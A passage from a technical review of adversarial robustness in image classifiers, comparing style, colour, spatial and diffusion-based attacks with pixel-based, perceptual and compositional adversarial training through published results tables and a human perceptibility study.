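If models fail on restyled images because they saw none in training, training on such images should help. Xu and colleagues tested this in a preliminary experiment on CIFAR-10. They trained a ResNet-18 in four ways and attacked 1,000 test images with the style attack, PGD and two semantic attacks. One semantic attack shifts the hue and saturation of the whole image, and the other alters its colours and texture. The table gives each attack's success rate, so lower is better for the defender.

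| Training | Clean accuracy | Feature-space | Hue | Colour and texture | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.1% | 100% | 62.2% | 100% | 99.6% |
| PGD | 78.1% | 94.0% | 65.1% | 78.8% | 44.2% |
| Colour and texture | 76.9% | 95.7% | 69.9% | 66.2% | 62.5% |
| Feature-space | 82.4% | 73.3% | 48.3% | 92.7% | 92.7% |

PGD training cut the PGD attack's success rate by more than half. It also cut the colour-and-texture attack's success rate by 21 points (the paper's text says 22), so robustness to small pixel changes can carry over to some larger changes. But it lowered the feature-space attack's success rate by only six points and slightly increased the hue attack's.

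Feature-space training cut the success rate of its own attack by 27 points and that of the hue attack by 14, but PGD still succeeded 92.7% of the time. Xu and colleagues conclude in a conference poster that pixel defences are insufficient for feature space "and vice versa". Training on the colour-and-texture attack doesn't fit this division, since it cut PGD's success rate by 37 points, slightly more than that of the colour-and-texture attack itself.

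Even after the model was trained on the style attack, the attack still succeeded almost three times in four. One reason may be that Xu and colleagues limited feature-space training to 25 passes through the data, compared with 100 for the other kinds, because each image needed 400 search steps. Increasing the steps from 50 to 200 cut the attack's success rate from 83.2% to 73.7%, but doubling them to 400 lowered it only to 73.3%. With 200 steps, the rate was 66.4% for a deeper network and 72.5% for a wider one.

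The PGD test in this experiment was also easy, with a limit of 4/255, half the limit in training, while the style attack ran at full strength for 2,000 steps. The table is therefore better for comparing the same attack across models than different attacks on one model.

### Later tests on robust models

In *Bounded Adversarial Attack on Deep Content Features*, Xu, Tao and Zhang, three of the original researchers, tested the attack again on an adversarially trained ImageNet network with 152 layers. They counted an attack as successful if the correct class dropped out of the model's top five answers. The style attack with a shallow encoder succeeded 66% of the time, while an iterative pixel attack with a limit of about 10/255 succeeded 58% of the time. This gap is much smaller than the 2021 results would suggest. The encoder in the 2021 ImageNet tests was deeper and so could change textures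 and outlines as well as colours, which may explain part of the difference.

They also call their earlier attack's changes "quite noticeable in human eyes", because the style change spreads over the whole image. Their new attack has no decoder and no pixel limit. It alters the pixels directly but restricts how far each inner activation may move, relative to that activation's usual range. For example, with a limit of ten percentage points, an activation at the 60th percentile of its values on the training images can move between the 50th and 70th percentiles. A fixed numerical limit would restrict activations less evenly, because a change of 0.5 can be large near the middle of an activation's range and trivial at the extremes.

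At a moderate setting, this attack succeeded 97% of the time on the adversarially trained network, and people took the altered image for the real one in 36% of cases. At its mildest setting, it succeeded 61% of the time, about as often as the pixel attack. Its changes were less than half as large as the pixel attack's in ℓ2 distance, but almost three times as large in ℓ∞ distance. Small changes in feature space can therefore get past pixel-based training without altering a picture's overall style.

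Another research group, Liu, Zhang and Zhang (2022), tested robust models on restyled ImageNet images in *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes*. One of the three, Hongyang Zhang, is also the first author of TRADES. They made the images with a group of undefended networks, without using the robust models' gradients.

The original style attack transferred poorly, even with factors of up to 3. Liu and colleagues strengthened it by adding momentum and randomly resizing the image during the search. They also raised the limit in stages, up to a factor of 3.5, and stopped once a second group of undefended networks no longer assigned high confidence to the correct class. The table compares both versions of the style attack with a transferred pixel attack, whose limit could reach 20/255, and with white-box PGD at 4/255.

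| Adversarially trained model | Clean | Transferred pixel attack | Original style attack | Strengthened style attack | White-box PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast (Wong and colleagues) | 66.9% | 64.7% | 59.3% | 28.5% | 35.7% |
| "Free" (Shafahi and colleagues) | 77.3% | 74.0% | 68.4% | 35.1% | 40.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 67.6% | 65.1% | 61.2% | 37.4% | 39.0% |
| ResNet-152 with denoising | 72.2% | 70.7% | 65.2% | 40.3% | 41.8% |
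| ResNeXt-101 with denoising | 80.3% | 78.7% | 73.8% | 47.8% | 52.2% |

The transferred pixel attack lowered these models' accuracy by at most 3.3 points, although its perturbation limit could be five times that of the PGD test. The strengthened style attack lowered accuracy by 30 to 42 points and did more damage than white-box PGD on all five models. Adversarial training on pixel changes therefore protects well against pixel attacks transferred from undefended models, but much less against style attacks transferred the same way.

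A factor of 3.5 allows much larger changes than the original 1.5, so some images may no longer show their original class. However, a large EfficientNet without adversarial training still classified 86.0% of the strengthened attack's images correctly, down from 99.5% on clean ones, which suggests that most images still showed the original object. The EfficientNet also kept more of its accuracy than any of the adversarially trained models, but its architecture and training differ from theirs in too many ways to isolate the cause.

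All of these robust models date from 2021 or earlier. A limited search found no white-box test of the style attack on the newer CIFAR-10 models that Wang et al., Bartoldson et al., and Wu et al. trained on millions of generated images. Those models are far more robust within 8/255, and the generated images may have exposed them to a wider range of colours and textures. It is unknown whether the newer models would improve on the older models' 7% and 9% against the style attack.

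## Do other semantic attacks show the same gap?

The style attack of Xu and colleagues is one way to fool a classifier without a pixel limit. Other attacks rotate or bend the image, recolour it, change its textures, or have an image generator redraw it. Pixel-based adversarial training gives almost no protection against rotation, but it seems to cut the success of several colour and diffusion attacks by half or more. The results are hard to compare because researchers measure the strength of each attack in different units, and many of them test a model on images made to fool a different one.

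### Rotating, shifting and bending a picture

Engstrom and colleagues (2019) studied attacks that only rotate and shift an image. The attacker chooses an angle, a horizontal shift and a vertical shift. With angles of up to 30 degrees either way in steps of two, and whole-pixel shifts of up to three in each direction, an image has 31 × 49 = 1,519 versions, few enough to try them all. Engstrom and colleagues found that gradient methods do not reliably find the worst version, so a test that relies on gradients could make a model look more robust than it is.

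Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 tests remain the clearest case of pixel-based training doing little to help. Training against ℓ∞ perturbations raised accuracy under the worst rotations and shifts by only about three percentage points.

Xiao and colleagues (2018) bend the image instead. Each position (u, v) in the new image takes its colour from a slightly displaced position (u + Δu, v + Δv) in the original. The displaced position usually falls between pixels, so the attack averages the four pixels around it and gives the nearest ones the most weight. It then searches for the displacements that minimise

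adversarial loss + τ · roughness

The adversarial loss is low when the model makes a mistake. The roughness is high when neighbouring positions move by different amounts, so the image bends gently when τ is large and can tear when τ is small.

Bending an image even slightly can exceed the pixel limit. Where a black pixel sits beside a white one, moving the sampling point a tenth of a pixel towards the white side raises the colour value from 0 to about 25, three times the usual limit of 8. The same displacement changes nothing in a patch of plain sky, so bending mostly alters outlines. At the sharpest edges, an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 covers displacements of only about a thirtieth of a pixel. Xiao and colleagues reported that the defences of the time were less effective against bent images than against pixel perturbations.

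### Changing colours and textures

Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) proposed the simplest colour attack. It describes each pixel by its hue, saturation (how vivid the colour is) and value (the largest of the red, green and blue numbers). The attacker shifts hue and saturation across the picture but doesn't change value. Shifting the hue of a dull red pixel (red 200, green and blue 100) by 30 degrees turns it orange and raises its green to 150. This change of 50 is more than six times the usual pixel limit, although the attacker has hardly any freedom in choosing it.

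ReColorAdv (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) allows more freedom. It applies one function to all the colours in the image, so pixels that start with the same colour end with the same colour. It could turn every red pixel light red, for example, whereas a PGD attack can take two identical red pixels and lighten one and darken the other.

Later attacks vary their changes across the picture. Bhattad and colleagues (2020) introduced cAdv, which gives an automatic colouring program misleading hints about which colours belong where, and tAdv, which alters textures. ColorFool, from the same year, mainly recolours regions that look natural in many colours, such as walls, and makes only limited changes to skin and sky. Natural Color Fool (NCF), from 2022, divides the picture into segments and recolours each one with colours found on the same kind of object in a large collection of photographs.

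Comparing two sets of tests gives a rough idea of how much pixel-based training helps. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) attacked an adversarially trained one, which RobustBench ranked as the most robust ResNet-50 at an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255. In both, the attacker worked directly on the model under test. The table gives the share of images that each model got wrong.

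| Attack | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Hue shift | 88.0% | 14.2% |
| cAdv | 97.2% | 30.8% |
| NCF | 91.4% | 92.2% |

Adversarial training appears to help a great deal against hue shifts and cAdv and not at all against NCF, but the two columns come from different photographs and possibly different attack settings. Fazlija and colleagues used only photographs that the model had classified correctly, while Jiang and colleagues also counted the 7% that the ordinary model got wrong before any attack.

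The hue result looks especially doubtful. Jiang and colleagues also made hue-shifted images to attack an undefended vision transformer, and an adversarially trained one misclassified 38.9% of them. Attacking a model directly normally works better than reusing images made to attack another model, so the direct attack's 14.2% may partly reflect a weak search.

Xu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment is smaller but better controlled, because they attacked an ordinary and a PGD-trained ResNet-18 in the same way. PGD training made the colour-and-texture attack less successful but did not help against the hue attack. The benefit against hue shifts on ImageNet may therefore be smaller than it appears, or may not extend to small images.

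NCF probably succeeds in large part because it can recolour the object and its background separately and by large amounts. People found its images the most obviously altered of the six kinds that Fazlija and colleagues tested. If the attacks were compared at equal visibility, NCF's success rate might be closer to the others'.

### Benchmarks with many attacks

A model that resists one colour attack may fail on another, so some researchers test each model on many attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues built ImageNet-UA (for "unforeseen adversaries") from eighteen new attacks that the usual pixel norms do not describe. Some overlay snow or wood grain, and the attacker adjusts the pattern until it fools the model. Developers are supposed to train without these attacks, so the benchmark measures robustness to attacks the model did not see in training. Kaufmann and colleagues found that a range of existing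 techniques improved this robustness.

MultiRobustBench (Dai et al., 2023) tests 16 defended models against nine kinds of attack, including pixel, spatial and colour changes. Each attack runs at 20 strengths, for a total of 180 tests per model. According to *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of robustness testing, the results showed that average robustness had improved, but every model did worse than random guessing under the worst attack.

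That is possible because random guessing ignores the picture, so no attack can make it less accurate, but an attack can reduce an image classifier's accuracy to zero.

The worst-case score depends heavily on which attacks and strengths the benchmark includes. One very strong setting is enough to give a model a low score, even if it leaves the images barely recognisable. In the average, by contrast, good results on many mild attacks can hide a complete failure on one. In his own tests of leading models, Talluri found that worst-case robustness was 23.5 points below the average.

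### How an attacker steers a diffusion model

Rotation, hue shifts and colour maps each change one property of an image. Most recent attacks without a pixel limit use a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image and can change shape, texture, colour and background together.

Many of them work on a latent, a compressed version of the image. If z₀ is the latent of the original image, its noisy version at step t is

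z_t = √ᾱ_t · z₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · noise

The number ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. At ᾱ_t = 0.64, for example, the noisy latent is 0.8 times the original plus 0.6 times the noise. A trained network predicts the noise, and the generator uses the prediction to take one step back towards a clean image. With a deterministic method called DDIM, the attacker can run the steps in reverse to find a noisy latent that regenerates a particular photograph almost exactly.

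A common attack, used by ACA (2023) and by Jiang and colleagues' APA, then proceeds as follows:

1. Invert the photograph to its noisy latent, z_T.
2. Remove the noise step by step, decode the result into an image and run it through the classifier.
3. Compute how the classifier's loss changes with each entry of z_T.
4. Take a signed step that raises the loss, and keep every entry within a fixed distance of its original value.
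5. Repeat from step 2 with the new z_T.

APA runs PGD on a noisy latent instead of the pixels. It takes ten steps of 0.04 and lets each entry of the latent change by at most 0.4, but a small change in the latent can produce a large change in the picture. APA therefore first trains a small set of extra weights on the original photograph alone, so that the generator still reproduces it when the latent is disturbed.

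The gradient in step 3 has to pass through every denoising step, which takes a lot of memory. ACA avoids this by treating the whole sequence of steps as multiplication by a constant. The stronger version of APA computes the gradient through every step, keeping only some intermediate results in memory and recalculating the rest. Across four source models, this raised its average success on other undefended networks by 11.9 points over the version that uses ACA's shortcut.

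An attacker can also steer the image during denoising. Huang and Tang (2025), in *ScoreAdv*, let the generator take a normal step to x̄ and then nudge the result towards the class they want the classifier to choose:

x̃ = x̄ + σ² · s · ∇ log p(target class | x̄)

Here σ is the amount of randomness in that step, s sets the strength of the nudge, and p is the classifier's probability for the target class. The generator still follows the true class. If the true class is "dog" and the target is "cat", each step pulls the picture towards a convincing dog, while the nudge makes the classifier more likely to label it "cat". If the attacker wants the result to resemble a particular photograph, the method also blends in that photograph's most important regions at every step.

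Both methods need the classifier's gradients. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses only its output probabilities. The strongest unguided version of the attack makes small random changes to the latent, checks which ones raise the probability of a wrong class, and uses the results to estimate a direction in which to move the latent. It does this during the last five of 20 denoising steps, with up to 60 queries at the start and after each of the five steps, or at most 360 per image. The attack can also guide the generator towards the wrong class that currently has the highest probability, which makes the attack stronger but can add visible features of that class.

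Some attacks start from a written description instead of a photograph. In *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) look for any image that matches a description but that a classifier gets wrong. At each stage, they roughly predict the finished image in one to four large denoising steps, then use that prediction to decide how to change the current noisy version. This avoids the common problem of changes that look useful early on but no longer fool the classifier once the image is finished. But there is no original photograph to compare the result with, so whether the attack counts depends on what people think the description covers.

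### Diffusion attacks aimed at a robust model

Fazlija and colleagues tested three diffusion attacks on their adversarially trained ResNet-50. DiffAttack succeeded on 45.2% of images, ACA on 42.8% and AdvPP on 8.1%. On ordinary ResNet-50 models, DiffAttack reached 87.0% in Huang and Tang's tests and ACA reached 88.3% in Jiang and colleagues'. Pixel-based adversarial training therefore seems to halve the success of these two attacks, though the same caution applies about comparing results from different papers.

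Huang and Tang report a similar drop for their own attack. It succeeded on 93.4% of images against an undefended Inception-v3, an older ImageNet network, but on 57.6% and 48.1% against two adversarially trained networks of the same family. The 93.4% comes from attacking the model directly, but Huang and Tang do not separate direct from transferred attacks in their results on defended models. Images they made against Inception-v3 fooled other undefended networks 49.8% of the time on average, so if the results on defended models also come from transfer, those models did about as badly as undefended ones.

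### Images transferred to robust models

In a large transfer test, Jiang and colleagues used an undefended vision transformer, ViT-B, to make altered images, then tested many other models on the same images. The table gives the share of these images that each model got wrong. DiffPGD perturbs the pixels and then uses a diffusion model to redraw the image. The APA results are for its stronger version.

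| Attack | Inception-v3, ordinary | Inception-v3, adversarially trained | Swin-B transformer, ordinary | ViT-B transformer, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 6.8% | 3.5% | 8.4% |
| Hue shift | 26.9% | 25.7% | 19.9% | 38.9% |
| cAdv | 27.0% | 19.9% | 18.4% | 20.6% |
| tAdv | 22.8% | 17.7% | 16.3% | 11.3% |
| ColorFool | 13.9% | 17.8% | 8.9% | 31.2% |
| NCF | 25.3% | 27.4% | 20.0% | 35.8% |
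| DiffPGD | 40.9% | 32.1% | 42.1% | 19.7% |
| ACA | 58.8% | 59.8% | 55.5% | 51.1% |
| APA | 74.8% | 72.5% | 73.4% | 42.1% |

On the Inception networks, adversarial training helped only somewhat against DiffPGD, cAdv and tAdv, and hardly at all against ACA, APA, hue shifts and NCF. But this Inception model was trained with ensemble adversarial training, an older method that uses adversarial examples made against other networks, so these results are weak evidence about PGD or TRADES.

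The adversarially trained ViT-B is a newer and more relevant test. It misclassified far fewer APA and DiffPGD images than the ordinary Swin-B, but many more hue-shifted, ColorFool and NCF images. The comparison isn't ideal, because Swin-B is a different kind of transformer and made fewer mistakes even on unaltered images.

An undefended ViT-B is closer in design to the adversarially trained ViT-B and has almost the same error on unaltered images, 8.9%. Jiang and colleagues used this undefended model to make the images in the table, so its transfer results have to come from images made on a ResNet-50. It misclassified 35.3% of the hue-shifted images and 36.8% of the NCF images, about the same as the adversarially trained ViT-B. This comparison therefore shows neither harm nor benefit from adversarial training against these two attacks, so the apparent harm disappears.

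ColorFool is the exception, as the undefended ViT-B misclassified 15.4% of ColorFool's images, half as many as the adversarially trained one. Pixel-based training may have made the model more sensitive to this kind of recolouring. Xu and colleagues' hue result also hints at this, but neither comparison is controlled well enough to be sure.

Adversarial training protects better against APA. The undefended ViT-B misclassified 75.6% of APA images, and the adversarially trained one 42.1%. One possible reason is that APA, despite having no pixel limit, still adds faint patterns like those in ordinary adversarial examples, which adversarially trained models have learned to ignore. DiffPGD fits this explanation, since it starts with a pixel perturbation and also lost much of its effect. ACA is harder to explain, because its method is close to APA's but it fooled the adversarially trained ViT-B almost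 as often as the undefended one (51.1% versus 52.9%).

Chen and colleagues tested whether querying the defended model itself makes a difference. They used four adversarially trained Inception-type networks, which averaged 83.2% accuracy on unaltered images. Transferred APA images lowered this to 16.5%. Their own attack lowered it to 15.5% with 360 queries per image and to 9.6% with 720. The same attack lowered accuracy on eleven undefended models to 21.3% and 12.1% at these query counts, so these defended networks were no harder to fool. Three of the four were trained with ensemble adversarial training, so the ResNet-50 and the ViT-B are more relevant evidence on PGD-style training. Both show some resistance to diffusion attacks.

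Nearly all the robust models in these comparisons were trained with an ℓ∞ limit, so the results do not show whether ℓ2 training would do better or worse against recoloured or redrawn images.

### Can people tell that the images are altered?

All these success rates assume that the altered images still show their original class. Fazlija and colleagues wrote a definition that makes the assumption explicit. It covers images made by altering an original that has one correct label and that the model classified correctly. The altered version is an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

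- Class: people most often give the altered image the same label as the original.
- Success: the model gives it a different label.
- Imperceptibility: people rate altered and real images as almost equally real, with average ratings at most Δ apart.

The third condition is stricter than this report's definition, which requires only that the class stay the same. A photograph with an obvious purple tint that still plainly shows a dog would fail the third condition, but a classifier that calls it a truck has made a mistake.

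Their study tested the third condition. They invited 599 people online, and 346 remained after tests of colour vision, understanding of the task and attention. Each participant rated 50 real ImageNet photographs and 50 images altered by one of the six attacks, on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Six more items checked their attention.

Fazlija and colleagues tested for equivalence, whereas most studies test for a difference between two groups. Failing to find a difference does not prove that the groups are alike, since the study may have been too small. An attack passes the equivalence test only if the data rule out a difference of more than 0.2 points in either direction. They chose this margin because the average rating of real photographs varied by about that much in their simulations.

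No attack passed. The table lists them from the most to the least successful against the adversarially trained ResNet-50.

| Attack | Altered images | Real photographs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCF | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| ACA | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| cAdv | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| Hue shift | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| AdvPP | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |

Even AdvPP, the least noticeable attack, missed the margin by a factor of more than five, and it rarely fooled the model. Apart from cAdv, the attacks that fooled the model more often also produced images that looked more altered. Fazlija and colleagues suggest that a robust model may force attackers to make more visible changes, but they did not test this by repeating the study with images made against an ordinary ResNet-50. If they are right, adversarial training has some value even when it does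 not stop the attack.

The study is a demanding test of imperceptibility because participants had just read about common ways to alter images and knew they were supposed to spot alterations. Someone glancing at a photograph online would probably miss more of them. Participants also gave real photographs lower ratings when they saw them mixed with AdvPP or ACA images, a sign that these attacks made people less sure of what was real.

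Automatic measures of image quality are a poor substitute for human ratings. Fazlija and colleagues calculated the Fréchet distance, which compares the statistics of two sets of images, and it ranked NCF as the most realistic attack and AdvPP as the least, the reverse of how people rated them. Sample size may explain part of this mismatch, because the distance tends to be too high for small sets and AdvPP produced only about 240 successful images, compared with more than 2,700 for NCF. Chen and colleagues use a version of this distance to claim better image quality than earlier attacks, so their claim also needs to be tested with human ratings.

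GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model, came closer to the human ratings. It flagged 94.7% of NCF images and at least 88% of those from cAdv, DiffAttack and the hue shift, but only 61.4% of ACA images and 29.5% of AdvPP images. It costs about $5 for a full set of images, compared with roughly £215 for a human study, so it could serve as a first check for obvious alterations.

### Do they still show the original class?

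The ratings don't show whether the images kept their class, because participants judged how altered an image looked and did not name what it showed. Hue shifts and recolouring probably preserve the class in most cases because the outlines stay the same, but some classes depend on colour. One of Fazlija and colleagues' example photographs shows a green lizard, which is its own ImageNet class, and NCF coloured it a prominent, unrealistic red. It would be reasonable for a person or a model to stop labelling it a green lizard.

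The doubt is greater for some diffusion attacks. According to Fazlija and colleagues, ACA produces entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the originals and often show the main object abstractly. If some of those objects have become unrecognisable or turned into something else, ACA's 42.8% success rate overstates how often the robust model made a real mistake. The same applies to ACA's transfer results and possibly to APA, whose image quality Jiang and colleagues assessed with automatic measures and their own inspection.

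Correcting the success rate would require people to name the object in each altered image, as they did in Bartoldson and colleagues' study of AutoAttack. Attacks with no pixel limit can more easily change an image's true class, so this check matters more for them.

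## Can adversarial training be extended to feature-space and semantic changes?

The min-max objective of adversarial training allows a developer to replace the pixel-based perturbation set with any set S(x) of altered versions of an image x. A good S(x) contains the changes that matter but no pictures of another class. The attack also has to search S(x) quickly, because training repeats the search for every batch. Xu and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they trained a model on restyled images and their attack still succeeded almost three-quarters of the time.

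### Several pixel limits at once

The most cautious extension keeps pixel distances but uses several of them. Tramèr and Boneh had already trained models on the worse of two attacks for each image. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter train against ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 changes, with limits of 0.03, 0.5 and 12 on CIFAR-10. An ℓ1 limit of 12 allows an attacker to move twelve colour values from one extreme to the other. S(x) is the union of the three sets, so an attacker can use any one of the limits but can't combine them.

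There are several ways to search this union. MAX runs PGD separately under each limit and trains on the result with the highest loss, while AVG trains on all three results. Multi steepest descent (MSD), the new method, runs a single attack that considers all three limits at every step:

1. From the current δ, take three alternative steps, each in the direction that raises the loss fastest for its norm. The ℓ∞ step changes every colour value equally, and the ℓ1 step changes only the few values with the steepest slopes.
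2. Project each result back into its own set.
3. Keep the one with the highest loss and continue from there.

MSD can therefore begin with a few large changes and end with many small ones, a route that no separate PGD run would take.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean | ℓ∞ attacks | ℓ2 attacks | ℓ1 attacks | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| MAX | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
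| AVG | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| MSD | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

In the last column, an image counts as robust only if every attack on it fails. MSD's score there is triple the ℓ∞ model's, while its accuracy is only 2.7 points lower under ℓ∞ attacks and 2.2 points lower on clean images. The attacks covered 1,000 test images, so differences of a point or two could be due to chance.

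MSD did best on both MNIST, with 58.4%, and CIFAR-10. MAX did better than AVG on MNIST (42.1% against 34.9%) but worse on CIFAR-10. Maini and colleagues found masked gradients in many of the MNIST models trained with MAX and AVG. Nearly all of these models kept more than 50% accuracy against gradient attacks, but a gradient-free attack lowered their accuracy sharply. The models had learned threshold filters like those in Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network. MSD models had fewer such filters and were easier to tune.

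MAX and AVG multiply the compute needed for the attack by the number of limits, which is three here. All three methods still define S(x) by pixel distance, so most rotations and tints fall outside it.

### A distance closer to human perception

A distance could define a more useful set of allowed changes if it matched human judgement better than a pixel norm does, even if the match were imperfect. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) tried one called LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*. LPIPS compares the deep features that a network produces for two images.

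At each position in a layer, LPIPS treats the activations in all channels as a list and divides the list by its ℓ2 length. It then divides the layer's numbers by the square root of the number of positions, so that large layers do not dominate. If φ(x) is the combined list for all layers, the distance is

d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

LPIPS compares the pattern of activations across channels and ignores their overall strength, because it divides the activations at each position by their length. Suppose a layer has one position and two channels. An image with activations (3, 4), which have length 5, gives (0.6, 0.8). A second image with activations (6, 8) also gives (0.6, 0.8), so the distance between the two is zero. A third image with activations (4, 3) gives (0.8, 0.6), which is about 0.28 from the other two.

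Laidlaw and colleagues compared LPIPS distance, calculated with the early ImageNet classifier AlexNet, against human judgement. They showed people an original and an altered image for one second each and asked whether the two were the same. Across seven kinds of attack at three strengths, the average LPIPS distance had a correlation of 0.94 with how often people noticed a difference. This correlation is between averages for whole attacks, so LPIPS may be less reliable for a single image.

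Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) defines S(x) as all images within an LPIPS distance ε of x. This set has no simple shape, so an attacker can't return to it by clipping colour values. One of the paper's attacks, Perceptual PGD, approximates both the loss and φ as linear around the current image and calculates the step that raises the loss most for a given LPIPS change. It then moves the image approximately back to the limit. The other, the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA), replaces the hard limit with a penalty and looks for

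max over x′ of margin loss(x′) − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε)

The penalty is zero inside the limit and grows steadily outside it. LPA adjusts λ until it finds a strong attack that stays within the limit. A faster version used for training skips this adjustment and the final correction, so some images end up slightly outside the limit, which matters little in training but would invalidate a test.

PAT can calculate LPIPS with the network it is training (PAT-self) or with a fixed AlexNet (PAT-AlexNet). The table compares both versions with PGD training and TRADES on CIFAR-10. The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 columns use AutoAttack with limits of 8/255 and 1, respectively. Bending refers to Xiao and colleagues' 2018 attack, and recolouring refers to ReColorAdv.

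| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | Bending | Recolouring | All four | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 52.5% | 23.3% | 9.2% | 60.6% | 4.6% | 0.0% |
| Worst of the four attacks | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| PAT-self | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 21.9% | 2.1% |
| PAT-AlexNet | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% | 9.8% |

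PAT-self did slightly better against all four attacks than a model trained on them directly, and it trained in a quarter of the time. Both PAT models resisted recolouring better than a model trained only on ReColorAdv, which kept 65.0% accuracy. But under ordinary pixel attacks, PAT-self was almost 19 points less accurate than a PGD-trained model, and PAT-AlexNet also lost 15 points on clean images.

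On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, PAT-self had 32.5% accuracy against five attacks, compared with 12.3% for ℓ2 training and 0.5% for ℓ∞ training. Its clean accuracy was 72.6%, compared with 75.3% for ℓ2 training and 81.7% for ℓ∞ training. The ℓ2-trained model was more accurate than the ℓ∞-trained one against bending (22.8% vs. 4.6%) but less accurate against recolouring (31.2% vs. 37.5%), so the choice of pixel norm affects robustness to some semantic attacks.

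PAT used none of these attacks in training, and Laidlaw and colleagues describe the result as robustness to unseen threat models. But nearly all the images that ℓ2 and bending attacks could break were also vulnerable to LPA, so many of the changes these attacks make were probably inside or near the set of changes PAT trained against. LPA, which searches that set more thoroughly, reduced accuracy to 9.8% for PAT-AlexNet on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% for PAT-self on ImageNet-100. PAT covers many kinds of change, but it protects far less well within its own set than PGD training does within a pixel limit.

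### Chains of colour, lighting and rotation

A developer can also write down the semantic changes directly. Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, built an attack from six changes, applied one after another:

- any shift in hue
- saturation multiplied by 0.7 to 1.3
- brightness raised or lowered by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1
- contrast multiplied by 0.7 to 1.3
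- rotation by up to 10 degrees either way
- an ℓ∞ change of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10

The first five each need only one number per image, such as the angle or the brightness. The attacker finds this number with PGD, taking signed steps on it as ordinary PGD does on colour values.

The order of the changes affects the result. If the attacker brightens a colour value of 0.5 by 0.2 and then multiplies it by 1.3 to raise the contrast, it becomes 0.91. In the opposite order it becomes 0.85. Six changes have 720 possible orders, too many to try for every image.

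Hsiung and colleagues turn the choice of order into a problem that gradients can solve. They keep a table with a row for each position in the order and a column for each change. Each entry is a weight, and every row and column adds up to 1. The attack then repeats these steps:

1. Build a surrogate image by applying, at each position, a weighted mixture of all six changes.
2. Compute how the loss on this image varies with each weight, and raise the weights that increase the loss.
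3. Rescale the rows and columns until they add up to 1 again.
4. Convert the weights into a definite order with a standard assignment algorithm.

Choosing the order this way, rather than at random, lowered a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 model's accuracy under all six changes from 10.8% to 3.7%.

Generalized adversarial training (GAT) uses this attack for the inner maximization. Training from scratch was unstable, so Hsiung and colleagues started from models already trained against ℓ∞ changes. The table gives CIFAR-10 results when the attack chooses the order of the changes, and "semantic" in the table refers to the first five changes.

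| Network and training | Clean | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Semantic | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 95.2% | 0.0% | 44.2% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, PGD | 87.0% | 49.2% | 21.3% | 3.7% |
| ResNet-50, PAT-self | 82.4% | 30.2% | 17.5% | 2.5% |
| ResNet-50, GAT | 82.1% | 41.9% | 66.6% | 21.8% |
| Wide network, ordinary | 94.0% | 0.0% | 29.9% | 0.0% |
| Wide network, TRADES | 84.9% | 52.5% | 8.1% | 1.5% |
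| Wide network, GAT | 83.2% | 42.2% | 66.7% | 21.9% |

GAT raised accuracy under semantic changes by 45 points over PGD training and by almost 59 over TRADES, but lowered accuracy by 7 to 10 points under AutoAttack and by up to 5 points on clean images. On ImageNet, accuracy under semantic changes rose from 9.0% to 38.9%, while accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 28.9% to 20.9%.

Ordinary models did much better than PGD and TRADES models under the semantic changes, including simple changes of brightness. The worst brightness change lowered the ordinary wide network's accuracy from 94.0% to 89.1%, and the TRADES model's from 84.9% to 69.7%. This is stronger evidence than the earlier transfer results that pixel-based training can increase sensitivity to colour and lighting, because the networks share an architecture and the attacker targeted each one directly. The sensitivity may arise because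 pixel-based training favours broad differences in colour, which a tint can reverse.

Hsiung and colleagues ran a control experiment to separate the effect of the worst-case search from the effect of training on more varied images. They applied random semantic changes to the training images in advance and continued training a TRADES model on them. This raised accuracy under the semantic attack from 8.1% to 47.5%. GAT's search added another 19 points, so random variation accounts for about two-thirds of the total gain.

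GAT took 28 hours to train the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 on eight data-centre GPUs when it searched for the order of the changes, and 16 hours when the order was random. Both times exclude the earlier ℓ∞ training. Searching for the order improved accuracy against all six changes by three points.

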